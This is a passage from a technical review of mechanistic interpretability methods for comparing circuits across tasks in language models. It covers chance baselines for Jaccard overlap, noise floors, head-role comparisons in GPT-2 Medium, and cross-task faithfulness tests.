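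Suppose four prompts have the circuits $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$, $\{a,b,e\}$ and $\{a,c,f\}$. At $P = 50\%$ the consensus set is $\{a,b,c\}$. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so Reuse@$P$ is 75%. At $P = 75\%$ the set shrinks to $\{a,b\}$ and reuse falls to 58%. At $P = 100\%$ only $a$ is left and reuse is 33%. If a second task has the consensus set $\{a,b,g\}$ at $P = 50\%$, the two tasks share two of four distinct units, so the Jaccard index is 0.5.

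A common shortcut is to average the scores over all prompts and rank the units once. This always returns a circuit of the chosen size, even when no two prompts rely on the same units, so it can't show whether the task has a consistent circuit.

### Overlap by chance

If two sets hold $a$ and $b$ units drawn at random from the same $N$, they share $ab/N$ units on average. Their Jaccard index is therefore about

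$$J_{\mathrm{chance}} \approx \frac{ab/N}{a + b - ab/N}$$

For two sets that each hold a fraction $q$ of the units, this simplifies to $q/(2-q)$. With $q = 10\%$, the value is about 0.05, so an observed index of 0.5 looks like strong evidence of sharing.

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is false for components. Suppose, for example, that two circuits in Gemma 2 2B each consisted of 22 of its 26 MLP blocks, chosen at random. Each circuit would contain 9% of the model's components, so the formula would give a Jaccard index of about 0.05. But the circuits would share $22 \times 22 / 26 = 18.6$ blocks on average, out of 25.4 in their union, so their Jaccard index would actually be about 0.73.

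A better reference value fixes the number of units of each type. If circuit $A$ has $a_t$ units of type $t$, circuit $B$ has $b_t$ and the model has $N_t$, the expected number of shared units is

$$\sum_t \frac{a_t b_t}{N_t}$$

Li and Subramani publish the size and make-up of their circuits, which is enough to compute both reference values for their data. The table gives averages over the 15 pairs of tasks, for EAP-IG circuits with $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$.

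| Components shared by two tasks | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if all components are equally likely | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Expected with the numbers of heads and MLP blocks fixed | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Observed | about 20 | about 30 |

In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap is nearly nine times what the simple formula predicts, but only two components more than two random circuits with the same make-up would share. The Jaccard index for this model therefore gives almost no information about the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the comparison with random circuits leaves about 14 shared components unexplained.

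Fixing the types doesn't remove every trivial cause of overlap, since MLP blocks with large outputs may still enter every circuit. In Gemma 2, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Random choice among the blocks would almost never produce such a match, but it seems unlikely that the model handles the two tasks in the same way.

A low Jaccard index can also hide overlap that is well above chance. The consensus set for addition in Gemma 2 2B has about 850 neurons, and the sets for the other tasks average about 2,440. If the sets were drawn at random from the 239,616 available neurons, the addition set would share about 9 neurons with another task's set. It actually shares about 25, nearly three times as many, but the Jaccard index is only 0.008.

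Unequal set sizes also limit the Jaccard index. In the same model, the consensus set has 173 neurons for one set of science questions and 6,874 for a multiple-choice task about colours. Even if the larger set contained the smaller one, the index would be only 0.025. To test whether one circuit lies inside another, an analyst should divide the size of the intersection by the size of the smaller set and report the result alongside the Jaccard index.

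The chance level of Reuse@$P$ depends strongly on $P$. Suppose each prompt's circuit consisted of 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, chosen at random for each prompt. Each block would appear in about 85% of the circuits. At $P = 50\%$, the consensus set would contain all 26 blocks and reuse would be 100%, but at $P = 90\%$, the set would be empty and reuse zero. High reuse at a low threshold is therefore weak evidence of consistency when the circuits contain most units of one type.

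### Consistent components, specific neurons

Li and Subramani applied the procedure to six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification
- CopyColors, the multiple-choice task about colours
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of science exam questions

The five models were Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each circuit came from 1,000 examples, and ablations used 200 others. Circuits were built from components and, separately, from neurons, with both EAP-IG and RelP.

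Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits by setting their units to zero. Necessity is the damage beyond that from ablating the matched random set, $R$, as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R\ \text{ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(S_P\ \text{ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})}$$

The specificity gap compares the task's own circuit with those of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$, the gap is

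$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

At $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$, the results were:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. Ablating the circuit for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions does. In neuron circuits, few neurons recur from one example to the next, but ablating those that do harms their own task far more than other tasks. For RelP component circuits, the small gap between harm to the circuit's own task and harm to other tasks comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models,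 where it is about 13 points. The gap is close to zero in the other three models.

Components are still reused at stricter thresholds. Under EAP-IG, mean component reuse was 60.8% at $P = 85\%$ and 38.5% at $P = 100\%$, so some components appear in the circuits of all 1,000 examples. Neuron reuse was practically zero at $P = 85\%$. Li and Subramani repeated the ablations with mean activations instead of zeros and found the same contrast between components and neurons, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

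Circuit size could affect the neuron gaps because the specificity gap, unlike necessity, compares circuits without matching their sizes. A task with a large circuit could appear specific because ablating that circuit removes more of the model. ARC Challenge in Gemma 2 2B appears specific despite its small circuit. Ablating its 173 neurons damages the task more than ablating the other circuits does, although these are about 15 times larger on average. The gap for CopyColors is weaker evidence of specificity because its circuit is large.

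Three tasks depart from the general pattern:

- **Addition.** Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits, at $P = 100\%$, into shared components and those exclusive to one task. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For all other tasks, the exclusive components harmed the other tasks about as much as their own, or more.
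- **Indirect object identification.** Ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Neurons that recur across the examples are evidently not the ones that select the right name.
- **Boolean logic.** Necessity was low for both components and neurons. In Gemma 2 2B this is unsurprising, because the model gets only 51% right when there are two possible answers, which leaves ablation almost no accuracy to remove.

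Li and Subramani tested whether features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. They used Gemma 2 2B and sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and 91–100% for components. Addition accounts for most of the difference between features and neurons, with reuse of 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, 226 on average against 2,242, but their reuse was also low. Autoencoders four times as wide did not raise reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

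The features also help explain the odd result for indirect object identification. Ablating the 256 features in the consensus set left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A consensus set can therefore leave out the part of the mechanism that an analyst wants to find.

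### Two readings of the shared components

The lack of specificity could be a failure of circuit discovery, if components are too coarse to separate the computations of different tasks. The neuron results fit this explanation, because smaller units do separate the tasks. Results from public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B fit it too. Reuse of components across the examples of a task was highest during the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44–67% with $P = 95\%$, when the model was still near chance on addition, CopyColors and the science questions. Consistent circuits in a model that can't do the task probably reflect general text processing more than a method for the task.

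The attribution methods also disagree with each other. At the component level, the mean Jaccard index was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A component circuit therefore depends more on the method than on the task. This is partly because the methods select different types of unit. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists entirely of MLP blocks, while heads make up 39% of the RelP circuit. But even in the two Llama models, where the methods' scores agree best, the overlap between methods is only 0.15–0.45. An analyst could learn almost nothing from comparing one task's circuit in an EAP-IG paper with another task's circuit in a RelP paper.

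The other reading is that the overlap is real, because every task needs some general-purpose components, such as MLP blocks that turn tokens into useful representations. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition, so they do matter.

The best place to look for such machinery is among the 14 MLP blocks and three heads that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B. Given the make-up of the six circuits, chance alone would produce about three shared blocks and almost no shared heads. The shared blocks could simply be those with the largest outputs, so the heads are more informative. One is the head that mostly attends to the beginning-of-text marker. Another, L15H18 (layer 15, head 18), sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth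 values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. The third, L9H21, divides its attention between the beginning marker and the prompt, and attends especially to the answer labels in multiple-choice tasks.

L15H18 looks like a general retrieval head, but the evidence is limited to attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, and what the head writes has not been tested. Coarse units may explain most of the shared MLP blocks, and real reuse may explain some of the shared heads.

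### Variation within a task

Even a perfect null model for chance overlap doesn't measure how much circuits for the same task differ when the analyst extracts them from different prompts. This variation is the noise floor, and a difference between tasks has to exceed it before it can count as evidence that the model treats the tasks differently. For example, if circuits for two tasks have a Jaccard index of 0.4, but two circuits for the same task also score 0.4 when extracted from different prompts, the score isn't evidence of a difference between the tasks.

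In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this floor by changing only the words in a task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and has to continue with the target. The correct method is the same whether the words are rare or common. They drew words from four bands of frequency in the models' training text, added a control condition that mixed the bands, and took three independent samples for each condition. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

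They extracted the circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through the connections between components one by one. It removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt changes the output by less than a set threshold. The overlaps between the resulting sets of edges were:

| Model | Same band, different sample | Different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
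| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia-1.4b, drawing new words from the same frequency band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. The overlap of 0.366 between bands therefore does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words with different circuits. The differences in the last column are statistically distinguishable from zero in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is very small compared with the noise.

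The noise also had little effect on the circuits' accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three samples from a band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on test prompts from another sample as on those from their own sample, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. When a model has several routes that can each carry a signal, removing any one of them changes little, so ACDC keeps one and discards the rest. Small differences between samples can determine which one it keeps.

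To test whether their method could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also built a case where the mechanisms really differ. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The mean Jaccard index was then 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, where circuit size alone would give 0.141.

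With a chance value and a within-task value, an analyst can place any comparison on a simple scale:

$$\frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{within}} - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The result is 0 if two tasks overlap no more than chance and 1 if they overlap as much as two samples of the same task. For the two rules, the result is 0.11. For the frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b, it is 0.95. The circuits for these bands hold about 2.8% of the edges, which gives a chance index of about 0.014. This chance index is probably too low because it assumes that every edge is equally likely to be in a circuit, but even a chance index of 0.2 would give a result of 0.90. The raw indices for the rules and the frequency bands, 0.211 and 0.366, are much closer together than the results.

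Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a grammatical task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Overlap within a frequency band was again close to overlap between bands, and in Pythia-410m the circuits from different bands were more alike (0.69) than those from the same band (0.63).

Measuring the noise floor requires little more than extra data and computing time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) starts from about 10,000 examples per task, draws four subsets of 1,000 and compares the four resulting circuits in pairs. It treats each prompt template separately because different templates activate distinct circuits. With this design, circuits from CEAP were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, a related attribution method. A simpler version splits the examples in half. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*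 (2026) used such a split on Gemma-3-12B. The circuits for any two text-rating tasks shared about half or more of their components, and the circuits from two halves of one task overlapped at least as much. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the sharing, and it usually makes circuits look less alike anyway. However, a split-half test doesn't rule out overlap caused by unit types, because this raises the index both within and between tasks.

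The floor depends heavily on what counts as the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports mean Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits from variants of one task, counting the top 5% of edges. Those values are no higher than many reported for different tasks. The paper also shows that a single index can reveal little about function. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of an entity-binding task had an index of 0.46. On the first variant, its own circuit recovered 93% of the model's performance and the second variant's circuit recovered 39%. On the second variant, its own circuit recovered 108% and the first variant's circuit recovered 96%. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it can't show that transfer works much better in one direction than the other.

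Changing a method's settings can also change the circuit it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and what it patches in, using an instruction-tuned Llama model. On the task of choosing a number greater than another, the overlap with the median circuit fell to 0.086. The noise floor therefore applies only to the settings used to measure it.

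Repetition can reduce the noise. Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, and this shared core retained nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines 1,000 deletion masks in each run. For image classifiers, circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds had pairwise overlaps above 0.95, even for the least stable of 100 image classes. An analyst working with language models would still have to show the same stability on fresh prompts.

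A study that covers many tasks can also compare groups of them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models and computes the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks. It compares the average overlap within a domain with the average across domains, then repeats this 10,000 times with the domain labels shuffled among the tasks. Shuffling leaves the neuron sets unchanged, so a general tendency of circuits to overlap can't produce a significant result. A prompt format shared by tasks within a domain could still produce one. Under RelP, Li and Subramani found overlaps of 0.46–0.86 between CopyColors and the science questions, which have little in common except that both are multiple-choice.

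### When one task is really several

Consistency can be low because of noise or because the task contains several kinds of problem that the model handles differently. In the second case, a single consensus set would describe none of them well.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this for addition in Gemma 2 2B. He divided the problems into 64 subtasks according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Instead of selecting a set of edges for each subtask, he gave every edge $e$ a score, the average change in a performance measure $L$ when the edge is ablated:

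$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{-e}$ is the model without the edge, and $x$ and $y$ are a problem and its answer. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit and compares soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between the soft circuits for the task's subtasks is high. Using the full list removes the need to choose $K$, but rank correlation gives every edge the same weight, and most of the 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B presumably have very little effect.

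When Sun linked subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families. In one, both operands had the same number of digits. In the others, the lengths differed by one digit, the first operand was longer, the second was longer, or the second had a single digit. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and most of the splits occur between 0.58 and 0.79. But the families also match differences in behaviour. For some lengths, swapping the operands changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%, even though the sum stayed the same.

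Different circuits are not always a sign of failure. Sun also gave the model phi-1.5 Boolean expressions with and without parentheses. If "not" is the only operator, parentheses don't change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a model that takes them into account should process the two forms differently. The circuits also differed in this case, but accuracy stayed stable.

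A third task, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, has no natural subtasks, so Sun divided the examples into five groups at random. Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step raised both accuracy and circuit stability. Sun points out that comparing random groups measures the circuit's sampling variation, not differences between kinds of problem. Such comparisons are a useful baseline for the addition result, because a correlation of 0.6 between two subtasks is stronger evidence that their circuits differ if random halves of one subtask correlate at 0.9 than if they correlate at 0.65.

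Sun's measure doesn't account for different circuits carrying out the same algorithm, which Makou and colleagues found for copying. Low stability and low overlap therefore don't establish that two kinds of problem have separate mechanisms, but they do indicate where to divide a task before forming a consensus set. Li and Subramani used only two-digit operands, which all belong to a single one of Sun's families, so their circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B may not apply to a sum such as 7 + 41,236.

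## Testing whether shared components do the same job

Two circuits can share far more components than expected by chance and still compute different things, and a model can carry out the same steps with different heads. To test whether two tasks rely on the same computation, researchers compare what each head reads and writes, use one task's circuit to predict how an intervention will affect the other task, or run one task through the other's circuit.

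### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

The standard example comes from GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits it uses for two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects. In IOI, the model has to name the recipient, for example by completing "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". A Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. In IOI, GPT-2 Medium always rates the right name as more likely than the other. In Colored Objects, it always answers with one of the three listed colours, but with the right one only 49.6% of the time.

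Merullo and colleagues found the circuits by path patching, which isolates the effect of one head (the sender) on chosen later parts of the model (the receivers). It needs two prompts with different answers, for example one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does, and four runs:

1. Run the first prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the second prompt and do the same.
3. Run the second prompt again with the sender's output from the first prompt. Hold the other heads at their stored values and let only the receivers respond to the change.
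4. Run the second prompt once more with the receivers' new outputs, and measure how far the logits move.

The search works backwards. It begins with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looks for the heads that determine where those heads attend, and so on. It found these steps:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads match the second "Robert" to the first | Mostly the same heads match "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the list |
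| Steer the copying | Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) direct attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15) bring information about the question to the last token |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and copy it | Mostly the same heads attend to "blue" and copy it |
| Demote a wrong answer | A negative mover head (19.1) lowers the logit of "Robert" | The same head has almost no effect |

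The two circuits contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them. Four belong only to IOI (the inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only to Colored Objects (the content gatherers). Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. Important heads cluster in certain layers, but even if they all came from one third of the layers, random sets would share only about six.

The 78% figure depends on the cutoff and the choice of tasks. Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each step, which they judged to be the smallest cutoff that included every head with a known role. They chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for IOI. Less similar tasks overlapped much less in the same model. The circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than) has 18 components, of which three also belong to the IOI circuit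 and four to the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shares four of its 16 components with both.

### Comparing what heads read and write

To test whether a head copies, the analyst measures over many prompts how much the head attends to a token and how strongly its output points in that token's unembedding direction. If the output promotes the token more when attention is higher, the head is copying. The main mover heads show this pattern in both IOI and Colored Objects. Head 19.1 shows the reverse in IOI, where more attention to "Robert" means a lower logit for "Robert". In Colored Objects, it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and usually puts less than 5% of its attention on the colours. It seems to do the same job there, but only weakly.

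Attention patterns can mislead, so a proposed role needs a causal test. If information about the question reaches the last token only through the content gatherers, blocking that route should reduce accuracy to chance, which is one in three because there are three colours. Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention from the last token to the question, and accuracy fell to 35%. When they did the same to three other heads chosen at random from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9%.

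Induction heads are the clearest example of a reused part. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", the head attends from a later "Harry" to "Potter", which can help the model predict "Potter" again. Researchers can identify these heads by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens, so the description of the heads' job doesn't depend on the tasks being compared. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the heads that detect repetition in IOI and Colored Objects score highly on this test, and three of them (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9) also contribute to Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they attend from the final "17" to the "32" that followed the first "17".

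However, later heads use the result in opposite ways. In IOI, the repeated name is the one to avoid, while in Colored Objects the repeated object shows which colour to copy. An analyst who knows that both tasks use induction heads knows how the model finds the repetition, but still has to work out how later heads use it.

The capitals task shows that whether shared heads do the same job can depend on how the job is described. Four of its seven mover heads are also movers in the other two tasks. In this task, they attend to "France" but promote "Paris", so they don't copy the token they attend to. Early MLP blocks have already added information to the vector at the position of "France", and the heads may be copying the capital from there. "Moves the answer from the attended position" fits all three tasks, but it is vague enough to fit heads that have little in common. A description is more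 useful if it implies a testable prediction, such as which token's logit will rise if the head attends elsewhere.

Comparing roles can also find reuse that measuring overlap misses. For each task, Merullo and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in two larger versions of GPT-2. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads did the same job in Colored Objects, with four copying tokens and one demoting them. These heads are less important in Colored Objects, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to reach the same answer.

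Lan, Torr and Barez (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared the circuits that GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B use to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. They found shared parts that play analogous roles in detecting members of a sequence and predicting the next one.

### Predicting an intervention from the other task

A stronger test uses the circuit for one task to predict the effect of an intervention in another. In Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium often copies the wrong colour from the list. Inhibition heads prevent this kind of error in IOI but don't help in Colored Objects, where their signal covers all the colours. If inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way in both tasks, changing the signal to cover only the wrong colours should correct the errors.

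On each prompt, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new errors. But the researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong ones, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model could have used these heads to solve the task on its own. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Making it attend to two wrong answers would help even if the tasks shared nothing else.

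The changes in the later heads are better evidence. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads that the researchers had not manipulated, those with larger direct effects on the logits before the intervention tended to change more (rank correlation 0.69). The IOI circuit predicts all of these results. One inhibition head, 12.3, also affects the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the gain in accuracy.

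The test with random heads described above was for the content gatherers. This experiment would be stronger with a similar control that forces randomly chosen heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colours and checks that the mover heads don't respond in the same way. Even then, the intervention would show only that the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads in Colored Objects. They normally don't, and Merullo and colleagues suspect this is because information about the question reaches the last token too late for the inhibition heads to use it. Without the intervention, the reused heads are those that detect repetition and those that copy.

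Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used artificial prompts to make a prediction of this kind about ordinary language. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C. Changing the number of each symbol changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They selected eight heads that accounted for much of this effect when the words were "yes" and "no". They then ablated these heads on prompts that gave sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

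The researchers chose the heads before they turned to the language task, so this is better evidence than an overlap between two separate searches. It shows that the heads matter in both settings, but not that they count evidence in both. They might only affect the choice between "yes" and "no", which both kinds of prompt require. Transfer was also unreliable among the artificial prompts. When Li and colleagues selected heads for one ordering of the symbols and patched them in prompts with another, scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching fully reproduces the effect and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone.

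### The same head with different inputs

Head 15.14 copies tokens in both IOI and Colored Objects, but its attention is influenced by inhibition heads in IOI and by content gatherer heads in Colored Objects. To compare a head's role across tasks, researchers should therefore also compare the signals that determine where it attends. Attribution graphs usually leave these signals out. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace them with a method called ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

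Before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s), \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The sum is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. It splits the score into channels, each with a direction $u_k$ for the position that attends, a direction $v_k$ for the position that receives attention, and a strength $\sigma_k$. Since $x_d$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score also splits by component. The part of one component's output that lies along one direction is a candidate signal.

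ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. It removes the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates become edges of the circuit. It does the same for the position that receives attention, then repeats these steps for the heads that sent the signals. The procedure takes one forward pass and uses no transcoders or corrupted prompts. Two circuits share an edge only if the same component sends its signal through the same channel.

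Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by Jaccard index. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters, according to whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more clusters, which corresponded to the wording of the prompt.

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small moves the correct name to the output in both clusters, but the signals that steer it in one cluster have negative cosine similarity with those in the other. In one cluster, the correct name comes second, as in a prompt that begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at the prompt's final "to", and head 9.9 attends from there to "Kelly" because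 the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item in a pair, so head 9.9 receives more general signals about parallel structure instead.

Head 9.9 therefore does the same job in both kinds of prompt if the job is defined by the head's effect on the output, but not if it is defined by how the model finds the name. An intervention on the head's output should carry over from one kind of prompt to the other, but an intervention on the signals that steer the head may not. Neither a list of important heads nor a plot of attention against output can show this difference.

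The multilingual model mGPT also used many of the same components when it solved IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names, regardless of language, so some signals must be common to several languages. Within those clusters they separated by language, which suggests that other signals are specific to one language. Languages with more similar syntax tended to have more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and circuit distance. This correlation is based on only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

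The labels are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and a language model also judged whether they fit. By the paper's statistical test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fit better than chance, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so two circuits that look alike could differ before that point.

### Running one task through another task's circuit

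Cross-task faithfulness tests a circuit as a whole. The analyst runs the model on prompts from task $A$, keeps the circuit for task $B$ intact, and replaces the signals outside it with those from corrupted prompts for task $A$. If $m_A$ is a measure of performance on task $A$, the score is

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_A(\text{circuit } B) - m_A(\text{corrupted})}{m_A(\text{full model}) - m_A(\text{corrupted})}$$

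A score of 1 means that the circuit for $B$ does task $A$ as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully corrupted run. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4 for the full model, −2 for the corrupted run and 1 for the circuit for $B$. The score is then $3/6 = 0.5$. Even the circuit for $A$ rarely reaches 1, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* divides the score of the circuit for $B$ by the score of the circuit for $A$. If the circuit for $A$ scores 0.85, the normalised result is $0.5/0.85 \approx 0.59$.

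Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used a version of this test on tasks with known relationships. They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations. Six work on a single string:

- copy it
- echo it, which adds the last symbol once more
- repeat it in full
- reverse it
- swap its first and last symbols
- shift its first symbol to the end

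The other four join two strings or remove one of them. For each operation, the researchers learned a mask over individual activations and replaced everything outside the mask with its average value. The masks kept between 13% and 39% of activations. The table shows the overlaps and the accuracy of each circuit on the other operation:

| Operations | Jaccard index | First circuit on second operation | Second circuit on first operation |
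|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Reverse, copy | 0.34 | 0% | 10% |
| Swap, copy | 0.37 | 65% | 16% |
| Swap, shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap, reverse | 0.42 | 27% | 1% |

The circuit for reversing a string overlaps more with the copy circuit than the circuit for repeating a string does, but only the repeat circuit can copy a string. The swap and reverse circuits overlap the most of any pair among the six operations, but they transfer poorly to each other's tasks. Over all 15 pairs, the rank correlation between overlap (Jaccard index) and transfer accuracy in the better direction is only about 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

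Transfer scores can also be misleading. Copying and swapping produce the same output except for the first and last symbols, so a circuit that only copies gets most of the swap task right. The copy circuit's faithfulness on the swap task averaged 0.64 over all output positions, but it was only 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks require different symbols, because the circuit kept copying. An analyst should therefore measure transfer where the two tasks have different answers.

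The replacement values may partly explain the poor transfer. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copy circuit on swapping, they replaced the values of everything outside the circuit with averages from the copying task. Those averages could push the model towards copying even when the prompt asks for a swap. The choice of replacement values affects every test of this kind.

The researchers also combined circuits by taking the union of two masks. The circuit for repeating scored 6% on the echo task and the circuit for reversing scored 0%, but their union scored 78%. The union did worse on the original tasks, with accuracy falling from 86% to 69% on repeating and from 96% to 10% on reversing. The gain on the echo task could mean that the network has modules that combine into new functions, but if the two modules simply worked side by side, both original abilities should have survived. Mondorf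 and colleagues suggest that adding the second mask shifts the activations of the first towards a state associated with another operation. Adding an equally large random set of activations to the repeat circuit would help to show whether the gain depends specifically on the reverse circuit.

### When overlap and transfer disagree

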